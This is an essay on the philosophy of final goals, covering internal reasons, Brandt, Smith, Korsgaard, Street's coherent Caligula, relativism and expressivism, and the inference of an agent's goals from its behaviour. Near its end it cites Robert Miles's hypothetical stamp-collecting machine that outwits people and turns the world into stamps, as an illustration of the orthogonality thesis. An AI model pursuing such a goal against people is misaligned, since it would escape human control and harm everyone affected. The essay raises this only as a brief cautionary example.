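Someone who doubts that there are independent facts about what is worth wanting can still think that people make mistakes about their goals. A man may spend ten years trying to become a barrister and find in his first month of practice that he hates arguing. His own reaction shows that he had the wrong goal, and we don't need a theory of value to say so. Several philosophers have built theories on cases like this, judging a goal by what the agent already cares about after correcting for his mistakes. They disagree about how much the corrected goals could differ from the ones he started with.

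### Williams on internal reasons

People are usually motivated, at least a little, by the reasons they have. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2008), for example, Max and Caroline are choosing a restaurant. She mentions its enormous onion rings, he mentions the parking, and both points influence them both. In *Internal and external reasons*, first published in 1979, the British philosopher Bernard Williams went further, arguing that a person has a reason to do something only if she could become motivated to do it by deliberating soundly from the motivations she already has.

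Williams called these motivations her "subjective motivational set". The set contains desires, but also loyalties, projects, patterns of emotional reaction and habits of evaluation, many of which may be unselfish. Reasons that depend on the set are internal. An external reason would be one she has regardless of what the set contains. Kant believed in external reasons. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Williams, Bernard Arthur Owen (1929–2003)* (1998), Kant thought that simply knowing that an act is right gives a person a reason to do it.

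In Williams's example, a drinker who wants gin is about to mix petrol with tonic because she thinks the petrol is gin. Williams denied that she has any reason to drink the mixture, because her desire for what is in the bottle depends on this false belief and drinking it won't satisfy her desire for gin. So people can be wrong about their reasons. They can also have reasons they don't know about, as the drinker might if there were real gin in the next cupboard.

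For Williams, deliberation includes much more than finding means to an end. A person can also deliberate by working out how to fit two plans into one week, deciding what would make for an entertaining evening, or using her imagination. Someone set on moving to the country may picture a wet February there vividly enough to stop wanting to go, and someone else may imagine a life she had never considered and begin to want it. Deliberation can therefore add and remove final goals, even though it always starts from what the person already cares about.

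To test the idea of an external reason, Williams used Henry James's story of Owen Wingrave. Owen's male ancestors were all soldiers, and his family insists that he join the army too. He hates everything about military life, and no amount of deliberation would lead him from what he cares about to joining. Suppose that his relatives know this and still say that there is a reason for him to join. Williams argued roughly as follows that they are wrong:

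1. If family honour is a reason for Owen to join the army, then he could join for that reason, and it would help to explain why he did.
2. An external reason can't explain his joining by itself, since he is supposed to have it even when he has no motive to join.
3. His coming to *believe* that family honour is a reason could explain it. But someone who believes this has a motive to join, and therefore an internal reason.
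4. So a defender of external reasons has to say how Owen could acquire the belief and the motive together. It isn't enough for a moving speech to sweep him along. He has to get there by deliberating correctly.
5. Deliberation has to start from motives he already has. If it could take him from those to the army, he had an internal reason all along. If it couldn't, he has nothing to deliberate from.
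6. So Owen has no external reason to join, and neither does anyone else in his position.

A realist will reject the fifth step, for much the same reason that rationalists reject Hume's claim that reasoning moves us only through what we already care about. Parfit would say that a person can recognise that something is worth doing without deriving this from any motive. Williams thought the realist had to explain what this kind of deliberation involves. Scholars also disagree about what Williams's argument was. Finlay, in *The Obscurity of Internal Reasons*, finds weaknesses in four versions of the standard reading and proposes another.

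Owen's case makes Williams's conclusion easy to accept, because few readers will side with the family. The conclusion is harder to accept when someone needs medicine but has no interest in getting well. Williams granted that if this lack of interest doesn't rest on a false belief and would survive deliberation, the patient has no reason to take the medicine. But he thought we seldom know that anyone meets these conditions. When we still insist that such a patient has a reason, we usually suspect that at some level he must want to be well.

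On Williams's view, critics can still call a man selfish or cruel, or tell him that things would be much nicer if he changed. Williams objected only when critics also called the man irrational after they had stopped claiming that his own motives would lead him to change, a move he called "bluff".

The account is vague about where sound deliberation ends. Williams said there is no fixed boundary between rational thought and inspiration or conversion, and he thought a good theory should preserve this vagueness. He may be right about how people think, but the vagueness makes the theory hard to use as a test of goals. Almost anyone might reach almost any goal if a sudden conversion counts as deliberation, and excluding conversions would require a reason.

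### Brandt's test and the grass counter

The American philosopher Richard Brandt offered a more definite procedure in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). In what he called "cognitive psychotherapy", a person repeatedly brings the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible and at suitable moments, without praise, blame or pressure from others. A desire is rational, in Brandt's sense, if it would survive this process or arise from it. Someone who grew up poor may crave money long after he has enough, and the craving may weaken if he keeps reminding himself how secure he now is. In that case the craving was irrational, even if it didn't depend on a false belief about his bank balance.

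Brandt was asking what would happen to a desire if its owner faced the facts, whereas Williams was asking what a person could reach by deliberating. The two tests mostly agree about the grass counter. Their verdicts depend on why he counts:

| Why he counts | Williams: has he a reason to count? | Brandt: is the desire rational? |
|---|---|---|
| He believes that botanists need his totals | No, because the desire depends on a false belief | No, if it fades when he keeps the truth in mind |
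| He came to fear people as a child, and counting keeps him away from them | No, if the fear rests on a false belief or deliberation would remove it; otherwise yes | No, if dwelling on how harmless most people are would wear the fear away |
| He has never pictured spending his days in any other way | No, if picturing another life would make him lose interest; otherwise yes | No, if the same thing would happen; otherwise yes |
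| He knows his options and simply enjoys counting | Yes | Yes |

The last row describes Rawls's man, so he passes both tests. The tests are still useful, because real people with strange goals are more likely to resemble the men in the other rows. A friend might reasonably urge the grass counter to spend a month doing something else before he settles on a life of counting.

Brandt's procedure can also remove goals that seem sensible. If a woman vividly imagined the other guests' digestion before each dinner party, she might lose all desire to eat in company, but that wouldn't mean she had been irrational to enjoy it. An honest official who pictures everything a bribe would buy might start to want one. Facts can change what people want without showing that they were mistaken. We can therefore accept Brandt's definition of a rational desire and still ask why we should want our desires to be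 rational in that sense.

### Smith's claim that rational agents would converge

On both of these tests, two people could have opposite goals and neither be mistaken. Michael Smith, an Australian philosopher, tried to avoid this in *The Moral Problem* (1994). He began, as Williams did, with what a person would want after deliberating well. According to Hills, he was mainly concerned with Williams's point that people can discover their reasons through deliberation. But he reached the conclusion that everyone has some of the same reasons, roughly as follows:

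1. To say that a person has a reason to do something is to say that she would want herself to do it if she were fully rational.
2. A fully rational person has no false beliefs, knows all the relevant facts and deliberates correctly. Deliberating correctly includes making her desires more coherent and unified, even if she has to add or drop final goals to do so.
3. When two people argue about whether there is a reason to keep a promise, they take themselves to be disagreeing about one question. So "a reason" can't just mean whatever each speaker would want if rational.
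4. So claims about reasons are true only if all fully rational people would want the same things for a given situation, whatever they wanted to begin with.
5. Fully rational people would converge in this way.
6. So there are reasons that everyone has.

Smith supported the fifth step by pointing to moral questions, such as slavery, on which argument led people who had disagreed deeply to agree. This is some evidence that argument can change what people care about. But the people who changed their minds about slavery probably already cared about suffering or fairness, and their opponents could appeal to that. The grass counter wants only one thing, so his desires are already about as unified as they can be. To show that he would come to share other people's goals, Smith would need to explain why adding more goals would make him more coherent.

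The clearest kind of coherence doesn't help us judge whether a goal is reasonable. In *A constitutivist theory of reasons* (2013), Smith calls an agent instrumentally coherent if his desire for a means is as strong as it should be, given how much he wants the end and how likely he thinks the means is to bring it about. Suppose that the grass counter wants an accurate total with a strength of 10 and thinks that a tally counter has an 80% chance of giving him one. His desire for the tally counter should then have a strength of 8, and if it has a strength of 2, he is instrumentally incoherent. But we get the 8 by taking the 10 for granted. Another man could want an accurate total with a strength of 0 and be just as coherent.

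According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011), Smith has since argued for further principles of benevolence and non-interference. If everyone had to accept these, there would be some convergence. He would need to show that a person who rejects them is defective as an agent, not just unkind.

### Korsgaard's argument that everyone must value humanity

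Korsgaard tries to show something of this sort. Besides arguing that there can't be a requirement to take means without requirements on ends, she argues that anyone who acts for reasons is already committed to valuing humanity, by which she means the capacity for rational choice. The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. People can step back from a desire and ask whether to act on it, so a desire gives them a reason only if they endorse it.
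2. They decide what to endorse by relying on "practical identities", the descriptions under which they value themselves. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Camille values herself as an artist, a French citizen and Auguste's lover.
3. Camille could give up any one of these identities, but if she gave up all of them, she would have no reason to do anything.
4. She needs some identity or other because she is a creature who has to choose for reasons. So whenever she treats one of her identities as a source of reasons, she is committed to valuing that capacity in herself.
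5. Other people have the same capacity, so she must value it in them too, on pain of incoherence.

If this is right, a Mafioso who values himself as a loyal member of his organisation is mistaken by his own standards. His loyalty gives him reasons only because he has the capacity to choose, and he disregards that capacity in the people he threatens. Korsgaard doesn't have to claim that moral facts exist independently of people's commitments.

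Many philosophers reject the fourth step, arguing that the condition of a thing's value needn't be valuable itself. Medical skill is valuable only because people fall ill, but that doesn't make illness valuable. Similarly, even if Camille's art matters to her only because she can choose, she needn't value the capacity for choice. Korsgaard replies that the problem disappears if valuing humanity is a principle of acting itself, so that nobody could act without being committed to it.

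It is also difficult to get from valuing one's own humanity to valuing other people's. A miser can value his own money without valuing anyone else's, and it isn't obvious why humanity should be different. Korsgaard argued that reasons, like the meanings of words, can't be private, so what counts as a reason for one person must be able to count for others. But the miser's rivals can understand why he wants his money without gaining a reason to give him more.

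Baker (2016), in *Contingency in Korsgaard's Metaethics*, notes that Korsgaard's argument is meant for sceptics who value something but think they have no moral obligations. The argument would not work on someone who valued nothing at all. Baker concludes that it answers some of the sceptics it is meant for, but not all.

Even if the argument succeeds, it probably doesn't show that the grass counter's goal is unreasonable. He could value himself as a counter of grass and respect everyone else in the park. Kant thought that people also have a duty to develop their talents, and the grass counter may be neglecting his talent for mathematics. But that duty would make his counting a problem only when it takes up too much of his time.

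### The shmagent

Korsgaard's argument is a form of constitutivism, a family of views that try to derive requirements of reason from what it takes to be an agent. On this view, some standards come with being a certain kind of thing. A house is meant to provide shelter, so we can criticise a leaking roof without asking what anyone prefers. If certain standards similarly define agents, perhaps nobody who acts can reject them.

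The philosopher David Enoch objected that a person might not care whether she counts as an agent. Ferrero (2009), in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*, quotes the speech Enoch wrote for such a person. She grants that without the aims Korsgaard describes, her movements don't count as actions or she as an agent, but she doesn't see why she should be one. "I am perfectly happy being a shmagent", she says, meaning something very like an agent but without those aims.

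Enoch compares agency to chess. The rules of chess specify how a knight moves, but they bind only people who have some reason to play, and the rules don't provide that reason. If agency is like chess, then people need a reason to be agents before its standards can bind them. Constitutivists would then have to explain where that reason comes from without appealing to the standards of agency.

Ferrero replies that people can't step outside agency the way they can step outside chess. Playing chess, running a bank and deciding whether to give up either are all exercises of agency. Someone can put the chessboard away while she considers whether to play, but considering whether to be an agent already involves weighing reasons, which is what agents do. So a shmagent who asks for a reason shows by asking that she is an agent.

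On Ferrero's view, people can stop being agents, as they do when they fall asleep or die. A man can stop on purpose by taking a sleeping pill. But until the pill works, he is acting for a reason and taking the means to his end, so he hasn't rejected the standards of agency.

Enoch could accept all this and say that being unable to leave a game doesn't give you a reason to try to win it. A prisoner forced to play chess every day for the rest of his life might move the pieces legally and not care whether he is checkmated. Constitutivists usually respond that the prisoner can still ask for a reason from outside chess, whereas nobody can ask for one from outside agency. *Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism* argues instead that agency could give agents genuine reasons even if nobody had a reason to be an agent. For instance, people may have had no particular reason to become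 parents and still have excellent reasons to feed their children. *The Shmagency Question* (2015) also argues that philosophers have overestimated the force of Enoch's objection, but suggests that both sides have misunderstood where the authority of agency's standards comes from.

Ferrero seems to be right that a person can't argue her way out of agency. But by "agency" he means only the capacity to act on what one sees as reasons, and to ask for reasons and give them. He doesn't try to show that anything moral follows from this capacity, which the grass counter and the Mafioso both have. Korsgaard needs a richer kind of agency that includes valuing humanity, and it is much easier to imagine someone who lacks it. Enoch could therefore replace his shmagent with a person who deliberates, argues and acts for reasons, but doesn't value humanity in anyone. Calling this person an agent wouldn't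 give her a reason to start valuing it.

### Street and the coherent Caligula

Sharon Street also defends a form of constructivism, the view that truths about reasons depend on the standpoint of the people who have those reasons. Like Korsgaard, Street thinks that certain standards come with valuing anything at all. For example, a woman who says that she has every reason to get to Rome, but sees no reason to take the only route there, doesn't really believe what she says. But Street thinks that these standards are purely formal, and that what a person has reason to do depends on what follows from the facts and the values she happens to start with.

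On this view, people can still be wrong about their reasons. A father may think he has reason to work every weekend, although this conflicts with almost everything else he values. He would be mistaken even if he never noticed. But two people who start with different enough values may have quite different reasons without either being mistaken about anything.

This is how Street defended the man who doesn't care about agony on future Tuesdays, and she accepts the same conclusion about a much worse case. Allan Gibbard, an American philosopher, imagined a version of the Roman emperor Caligula whose only aim is to make other people suffer as much as possible. He knows all the relevant facts, his values are consistent, and he reasons well about how to achieve his aim. Anyone who holds an agent-based view has to decide whether his aim is reasonable.

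Williams would have to say that Caligula has no reason to stop if nothing in his motivational set could lead him to stop. Williams can still call him cruel and say that other people have every reason to restrain him. But if Caligula's victims told him that he had a reason to spare them, Williams would have to say that this was false. Many people will find this hard to accept, since the victims seem to be giving the best reason there could be.

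Brandt's test would have Caligula dwell on his victims' pain as vividly as possible. For most people, this would weaken any desire to hurt someone. But Caligula might enjoy it and want to hurt them more. His desire would then pass the test because of that enjoyment, which is also what makes the desire horrifying.

Smith would have to say that Caligula would lose his desire to make people suffer if he were fully rational. It is hard to see why he would, since he already knows the facts and his desires fit together. Smith also can't treat him as an exception. If a fully rational Caligula would still want people to suffer, then fully rational people don't all converge on the same desires, and on Smith's account Caligula's victims have no reason to escape either.

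Korsgaard denies that there could be a coherent Caligula. She argues that because he values something, he is committed to valuing humanity, so he is mistaken by his own standards even if he never realises it. Most people want this verdict, but it depends on her argument. Caligula could reply that he values suffering and cares about his capacity to choose it only as a means. The diagnosis also seems a little odd, since if torture is wrong, one would expect that to have more to do with what it does to the victims than with an inconsistency in the torturer. Some Kantians instead accept that a coherent Caligula is conceivable, but argue that general facts about moral sensibility and people's dependence on one another still prevent him from having reasons to torture.

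Street says Caligula has reason to torture people. She doesn't approve of him, and she can add that nearly everyone else, given what they value, has strong reasons to stop him. But she can't say he is overlooking anything. A realist like Parfit would say this refutes the theory, while Street thinks it only sounds alarming because people expect too much of the word "reason".

Street also has to explain why morality should have any authority over the rest of us if it depends on values we happen to have. She compares it with love: a man might never have met his wife, and might then have loved someone else, but knowing this doesn't make him love her less. The comparison shows that people can care deeply about something while knowing that they might not have cared about it. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on constructivism, Michael Bratman has objected that love's power to move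 people is different from its authority over what they ought to do. For example, a man can love someone intensely and still wonder whether he should leave her.

James Lenman, another constructivist in the Humean tradition, thinks Caligula's goal can be criticized. He thinks that people work out what they have reason to do by deliberating together, as members of a community that lasts over time, and that this deliberation would rule out torture for fun. On this view, Caligula's failure is political rather than a flaw in his reflection. This seems to explain why a community would reject his goal, but it is less clear that it gives Caligula any reason to join the deliberation, especially if he can get what he wants by force.

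In later work, Street herself looked for an ethical standpoint that would suit everyone. Drawing on Buddhist thought, she suggested that every agent faces the problem of being attached to things that can be lost, and that an ethics of compassion might be the best solution. Caligula has this problem too, since he will grow old and his victims may escape. But this would give him a reason to be compassionate only if he cared more about escaping such loss than about making people suffer, and someone whose only aim is other people's suffering doesn't.

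## Standards drawn from the values of the person judging

Agent-dependent standards may give no grounds for faulting a coherent Caligula or a well-informed grass counter. People would still call Caligula's goal monstrous and the grass counter's goal stupid. They may just be judging by their own values, but that doesn't settle what they are claiming, since a person can judge by her values without making a claim about them.

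Suppose two people are watching the man counting grass in the park. Ruth, who values achievement highly, says his goal is unreasonable. Leo, who counts grass himself, says it is reasonable. They agree about what the man is doing, what it will achieve and how much he enjoys it. Philosophers disagree about what Ruth's remark means, and so about whether Leo is contradicting her.

### Stupid relative to what?

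Some viewers of Robert Miles's videos about AI safety complained that his imaginary machine, which cares only about collecting stamps, was too stupid to count as intelligent. Miles replied in a video about the orthogonality thesis, Bostrom's claim that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. He argued that an action is stupid only relative to a goal. Going out in the snow without a coat is usually stupid, but it may be sensible for someone who has just left a sauna and wants to cool down. We rarely mention the goal because most people share it.

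Miles said that an instrumental goal can be stupid if it is a poor way to achieve a further goal, as when someone looks for a pogo stick to reach a distant town. But he said that final goals can't be stupid, because there is nothing to judge them against. Collecting stamps seems stupid to us because it would be a poor way to get what humans want, and what humans want would seem just as stupid to a stamp-collecting machine because it leads to so few stamps.

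These remarks aren't quite consistent. If collecting stamps is stupid relative to human goals, then there is something to judge it against, and a person who calls it stupid may be right. Miles can support only the weaker claim that no final goal is stupid except relative to some other goal. His explanation also doesn't fit Ruth very well. She knows that the grass counter wants different things from her and that counting gives him exactly what he wants, but she still thinks he should want something else.

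Miles based his argument on the gap between "is" and "ought". "It is snowing" doesn't imply "you ought to put on a coat" unless we add another "ought", such as "you ought to stay alive". If he is right, every argument for a goal has to start from some claim about what ought to be. But such claims could still be true, and realists like Parfit think some are.

Finlay (2014), in *The Pragmatics of Normative Disagreement*, defends a more careful version of the idea that we leave the goal unspoken. On his "end-relational" theory, to say that someone ought to do something is roughly to say that a certain end is more likely to come about if he does it than if he does anything else. Which end is meant depends on the context. According to *Confusion of Tongues*, a review in The Philosophers' Magazine of Finlay's book on the subject, "good" works similarly and means something like "conducive to the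 ends that the speakers have in mind". Ruth might then mean that a life of counting makes the man's talent less likely to lead to new mathematics. This is a theory of what words mean, so it is compatible with Finlay's denial that reason requires people to take the means to their ends.

A speaker can judge an action by an end she doesn't share. A detective who hopes a fugitive gets caught can still agree that the fugitive ought to hide in the crowd, if the question is how he could escape. On a rival view, speaker relativism, the standard always comes from the speaker. On this view, as Dreier (2009) explains in *Relativism (and Expressivism) and the Problem of Disagreement*, words like "wrong" work like "I" and "here", which refer to different things depending on who uses them. When Ruth calls something wrong, she says it has whatever property her moral outlook assigns to the word. This would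 explain why people who call an action wrong usually have some motivation to avoid it. If "unreasonable" works the same way, then when Ruth calls counting grass unreasonable, she is saying that it falls short by her standards.

### Whether Ruth and Leo contradict each other

If Ruth is talking about her standards and Leo is talking about his, they could both be right. Dreier compares this to one person saying "I live in Colorado" and another saying "I do not live in Colorado". Those two speakers aren't disagreeing, but Ruth and Leo seem to be. G. E. Moore had already raised this objection to relativism.

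A relativist might answer that people in a conversation rely on a shared standard, much as "here" can refer to a place that includes both speakers. But Ruth and Leo may not share enough values to have such a standard. MacFarlane (2006) adds in *Relativism and Disagreement* that people can disagree without being in the same conversation. If he overhears ten-year-olds calling a knock-knock joke funny, he may think they are wrong, even though they don't know he is there.

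Finlay instead argues that people can disagree even when their claims are consistent with each other. In his example, a kidnapper forces Angie to play Russian roulette with one of two six-chambered revolvers. She knows that the left one holds one bullet and the right one holds three. She concludes that she ought to use the left one, which gives her a 5 in 6 chance of surviving rather than 3 in 6. Another captive, Bertie, knows that five people have already fired the left one and survived, and that nobody spun the cylinder between shots, so its next shot will be lethal. He whispers that she ought to use the right one.

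Angie's and Bertie's claims are each true relative to what the speaker knows, but Bertie still seems to disagree with Angie. Finlay's explanation is that each of them also expresses a preference about which gun Angie uses, and she can't satisfy both.

Finlay extends this to people with different ends. Frank is cutting down a tree so that it will fall on his neighbour's house, in revenge for the poisoning of his dog. Dora tells him he ought to stop, and he replies that he ought to cut it down. Each claim may be true relative to the speaker's own end, but Dora prefers him to stop and Frank prefers to carry on. Similarly, Ruth would prefer the grass counter to do something else, and Leo would prefer him to keep counting.

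But the two examples differ. Angie wants to survive, so she would change her mind at once if she learned what Bertie knows, whereas Leo already knows everything that Ruth knows. Only a clash of preferences is left, and that doesn't seem enough to account for Ruth's view that Leo is mistaken. If Dora had said "I want you to stop" and Frank had said "I want to carry on", they would have been in conflict, but neither would have said that the other was mistaken.

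Some relativists reply that moral disagreements involve contradiction less often than philosophers expect. Finlay (2017) quotes Joshua Knobe and Justin Khoo, who argue that some moral disagreements don't involve incompatible claims, and that a theory has a problem if it predicts that they all do. If they are right, the comparison with Colorado doesn't refute relativism by itself. But a relativist still has to explain why Ruth finds it natural to tell Leo "No, that's false".

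### One claim assessed by two people

On MacFarlane's own view, assessor relativism, Ruth can deny exactly what Leo asserts, namely that counting is reasonable. Whether that claim is true depends on who is assessing it. MacFarlane (2005), in *Making Sense of Relative Truth*, calls such claims "assessment-sensitive".

The difference from speaker relativism is as follows:

- **Speaker relativism:** what Leo says is true if counting meets *Leo's* standards.
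- **Assessor relativism:** what Leo says is true, as assessed by a given person, if counting meets *that person's* standards.

MacFarlane's main examples are claims about what is funny, delicious or likely, but he and Niko Kolodny later applied relativist ideas to words like "ought". If we extend his view to goals, Leo and Ruth are each wrong as assessed by the other, and nobody can correctly assess both as right.

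MacFarlane adds that people disagree only if, from any one assessor's position, they can't both be right. He needs this condition because two people can accept and reject the same claim without disagreeing. Suppose that "Joe is sitting" expresses a single claim whose truth changes over time. If you accept it at two o'clock and I reject it at three, we may both be right.

Dreier doubts that this solves the problem. Giving Ruth and Leo contradictory claims doesn't explain what is at stake between them if each claim is true from its owner's position. MacFarlane answers that anyone who asserts something is committed to defending it or withdrawing it. Ruth can challenge Leo and Leo can defend himself, but each will find their own case conclusive, so the argument may never be settled. MacFarlane suggests that such arguments may still be useful, because people find them uncomfortable and so have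 a reason to bring their standards closer together. This seems plausible for neighbours who have to decide how to use a park. But the discomfort gives Ruth only a motive to change Leo's values, not grounds for thinking that hers are better.

### Voicing a value without describing it

Expressivists think Ruth is expressing an attitude of her own rather than describing anybody's standards. The American philosopher Allan Gibbard first held that calling something rational expresses one's acceptance of norms that permit it, and later put the idea in terms of plans. As Dreier explains the later version, someone who says "Anthony ought to give battle" expresses a plan to give battle if in Anthony's circumstances, which can include his moods and family history. Ruth's remark would express a plan to do something other than count grass if she were in the grass counter's position.

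Ruth is sincere only if she has this plan, but she isn't reporting it, just as someone who says "it's raining" isn't reporting a belief.

On this view, Ruth and Leo disagree about what to do, like two friends when one says "let's go to the cinema" and the other "no, let's go to the symphony". Gibbard represents a judgment by the complete contingency plans it leaves open, where a complete plan covers every situation a person could be in. No complete plan fits both judgments, so nobody could coherently accept both.

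This also helps with sentences that mention counting grass without expressing an attitude toward it. A person can say "if counting grass is unreasonable, so is collecting stamps" without opposing either. On Gibbard's account, she rules out only the plans that reject counting grass but allow collecting stamps.

But Dreier argues that these sets of plans presuppose an account of disagreement rather than provide one. They show that one person couldn't coherently hold both judgments, but not that two people who hold one each disagree. If I plan to spend August in Rome and you plan to spend it at home, neither of us has to think the other is wrong. The philosopher Mark Schroeder makes the related point that some states of mind don't seem to be things one can disagree with. Ruth can't disagree with Leo's headache, for example. Expressivists therefore have to explain why people can disagree with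 the attitudes behind judgments about goals.

If expressivists can call claims about values true or false, Ruth is entitled to say that Leo's claim is false. The British philosopher Simon Blackburn uses the name quasi-realism for the project of explaining, on expressivist grounds, why people can talk about values as realists do. On a common version, saying "it is true that counting is unreasonable" adds nothing to saying "counting is unreasonable", so Ruth can say the first whenever she can say the second. She can't add that Leo is right too, because she would be endorsing the goal she has rejected.

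### Claiming a standard that doesn't exist

Unlike relativists and expressivists, the Australian philosopher J. L. Mackie thought that people who make ordinary moral judgments are claiming that certain things are objectively right or wrong, whatever anybody wants. He argued that these claims are false because nothing is objectively right or wrong, a view known as error theory. He thought objective values would have to be very strange things, since simply knowing about them would give a person a motive to act. He also thought that people's different ways of life explained their moral disagreements better than the idea that some of them perceive objective values badly.

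If Ruth's verdict is a claim of this kind, it is false. Leo's verdict is also false if he means that an objective standard supports counting grass. But if he means only that no objective standard condemns it, Mackie would have to agree with him.

Mackie's view fits how such judgments often feel. In *Gripped by authority*, Horgan and Timmons (2018) say that moral judgments seem to move us whatever we wanted beforehand, and to outweigh our desires and social conventions. Ruth's verdict may feel this way to her, and not like a preference such as her taste in music. But Horgan and Timmons explain this experience with a form of expressivism, so it doesn't show that people are claiming an objective standard. Mackie needs a further argument to show that Ruth is claiming one, and another to show that the standard doesn't exist.

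### If Ruth came to value counting

Now suppose Ruth asks herself whether counting grass would be reasonable if she came to value it as much as Leo does. If "reasonable" simply meant "valued by me at the time", the answer would obviously be yes. None of the views discussed here forces her to say that. They differ mainly in how they treat the remark that she would make later:

| View | Ruth's answer today | Her later remark that counting is reasonable |
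|---|---|---|
| Speaker relativism | No, by the standards she has today | True, because it would be about her new standards |
| End-relational theory | No, if the end is still new mathematics | True or false, depending on the end she then has in mind |
| Assessor relativism | No, as she assesses it today | False as assessed by Ruth today, true as assessed by Ruth later |
| Expressivism | No, if she rejects counting even for that case | False, she can say, because calling it true would mean endorsing counting |
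| Error theory | No, because nothing is objectively reasonable | False, like her present claim that counting is unreasonable |

*Relativism (2011)* describes the same change in matters of taste. If Joe thinks Vegemite is tasty and later comes to hate it, an assessor relativist will say he is then right to consider his earlier belief wrong. But the relativist also has to accept that the belief was accurate as Joe assessed it at the time.

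An expressivist can answer no because Ruth is using her current values to plan for a situation in which her values have changed. People often do this. Before an operation, a patient may tell the nurse to ignore anything she demands as the anaesthetic wears off. Miles compares changing one's final goals to taking a pill that would make one want to murder one's children. A mother would refuse the pill, even though she would approve of the murders after taking it. She can also say that killing her children would not be reasonable even then.

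Ruth could also answer yes. She may think that people have good reason to do what they enjoy, and that she would enjoy counting if she came to value it. But then she thinks her enjoyment, not her approval, would make counting reasonable, and she should say the same about Leo today. Expressivism doesn't determine which answer she should give.

It is therefore a mistake to argue as follows:

1. Ruth judges goals by her own values.
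2. So "counting grass is unreasonable" is true only relative to Ruth's values.

A juror also has to judge by the evidence she has heard, but whether the accused is guilty doesn't depend on what she heard. A Humean may object that a trial concerns a fact independent of the jury, and that there is no such fact about final goals. But the inference fails even if the Humean is right. Leo can agree that counting is unreasonable *relative to Ruth's values* while denying that it is unreasonable. If expressivism is correct, these are different claims, and Ruth can deny that her claim that counting is unreasonable would become false if her values changed.

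The difference between expressivism and relativism may be smaller than this suggests. Dreier shows that the formal versions of speaker relativism, assessor relativism and expressivism are nearly the same, since each links a sentence to different ordinary claims depending on a set of values or plans. Critics of reductive realism often say that it makes two conflicting judgments both true. In *Quasi-Realism for Realists*, Streumer (2025) argues that reductive realists can answer this charge by copying the moves that quasi-realists make, and that the remaining difference between reductive realism and expressivism is unimportant. If he is right, reductive realists can also refuse to say that Ruth and Leo are both right, which would make it even harder to infer relativism from the fact that people judge by their own values.

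But expressivism doesn't give Ruth any way to show Leo that he is mistaken. If she came to share his values, she would dismiss her present verdict just as confidently. Her standard still depends on the observer, as Hume's general point of view did.

### Whether we ought to leave other people's goals alone

People sometimes conclude that if no final goal is objectively better than another, one ought not to criticise other people's final goals. But this is itself a claim about what people ought to do, so we have to ask what kind of claim it is:

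- **For a speaker relativist,** it is true when a tolerant person says it, and may be false when Ruth does.
- **On the end-relational theory,** it depends on the end. Keeping quiet may be the best way to stay on good terms with the grass counter and a poor way to get him back to mathematics.
- **For an assessor relativist,** it is true as assessed by tolerant people and may be false as assessed by others.
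- **For an expressivist,** it voices opposition to criticising goals. A person can sincerely hold this view, but she can't derive it from expressivism.
- **For an error theorist,** it is false if it claims objective authority.

So none of these theories gives Ruth a reason to keep quiet that doesn't depend on her values or on some further end.

This doesn't mean that relativism refutes itself. A relativist can consistently hold that "verdicts on goals are relative" is true for everyone, because it is a claim about verdicts, not a verdict on anybody's goal. *The Way Things Go* similarly defends moral relativism against the charge that "anything goes", arguing that relativism is a view about what happens when people call something right or wrong, not about what they should tolerate.

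Enforcing the rule against criticising final goals can mean breaking it. Suppose a man's final goal is to criticise other people's goals. Anyone who tells him that he ought not to want this is criticising his final goal, so they break the rule and can't claim to be leaving everyone's goals alone. The rule might still be worth following, just as a library can have a rule against talking even if the librarian has to break it to tell someone to be quiet.

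Someone can also oppose a goal without calling it stupid. Miles wouldn't call the stamp collector's goal stupid, but he warned that a machine able to outwit us could turn the whole world into stamps. People who want to live have a reason to stop such a machine, whether or not its goal is unreasonable.

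## Whether we can tell what a system's goals are without judging them

Anyone who wants to stop Miles's stamp-collecting machine, or to say how well it is doing, needs to know that its goal is to collect stamps. Miles could stipulate that goal because he made the machine up. With a real person, animal or program, we have to work out the goal from what it does, and perhaps from what happens inside it. Some philosophers think we can't do this without assuming that most of its goals are sensible. If so, we have to judge which goals are sensible before we can measure anyone's success.

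### A stone that always succeeds

A utility function gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. We can't find out what a system wants just by finding a utility function that its behaviour maximises, because there is such a function for any behaviour. *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* constructs one by assigning 1 to whatever the system does at each moment, given everything that has happened so far, and 0 to anything else it might have done.

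We can score a stone in the park where the man counts grass, giving it 1 point for every second it lies still and 0 for every second it does anything else. After an hour of lying still it has 3,600 points, the maximum. If a child kicks it at noon, we can award the point at noon for rolling instead, and the stone still has a perfect score.

The recipe also works for the grass counter. If he loses his place and has to start the lawn again, we give him a point for losing his place, so he never fails at anything. This is like describing Maurice's holidays in such detail that none of his choices could conflict.

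Even if we allowed only utility functions that score states of the world, not actions, we could still say the stone's goal is to be exactly where it is. The restriction would also exclude some ordinary goals. For example, a runner may want to win without cheating, which depends on how she wins.

Even a stone maximises some utility function, so maximising one is no evidence of having a goal. Nobody can write down the stone's function without already knowing what the stone does, so the function is useless for predicting it. We need a further test, and simplicity is an obvious one. "He wants to know how many blades of grass there are" is much shorter than a list of everything the grass counter does.

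### Telling goals from mistakes

Simplicity is less helpful if the agent can make mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide an agent into a reward function, which represents what the agent wants, and a "planner", which turns those wants into actions. The planner includes all the agent's skills, biases and lapses, and an observer sees only the resulting actions.

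Suppose the grass counter writes down his running total every day from Monday to Thursday, but not on Friday. The obvious interpretation is that he forgot. Armstrong and Mindermann's three "degenerate" interpretations fit his behaviour equally well:

| Interpretation | What he wants | How he plans | What happened on Friday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible | An accurate total | Fairly well, with lapses of memory | He made a mistake |
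| Perfect planner | To write the total on the first four days and not on Friday | Perfectly | He got what he wanted |
| Perfectly bad planner | To write the total on Friday and not on the first four days | He always picks the worst option | He failed, as he did every other day |
| Planner that ignores its goal | Nothing in particular | He would do the same things whatever he wanted | He neither succeeded nor failed |

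Watching him for longer doesn't help. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the man would do in every situation, and all four interpretations still fit. Any goal fits if we combine it with a planner that ignores goals and produces the man's behaviour. Asking him doesn't help either, because his answer is more behaviour to interpret. A perfectly bad planner might say he wants an accurate total because saying so is the worst way to get what he really wants.

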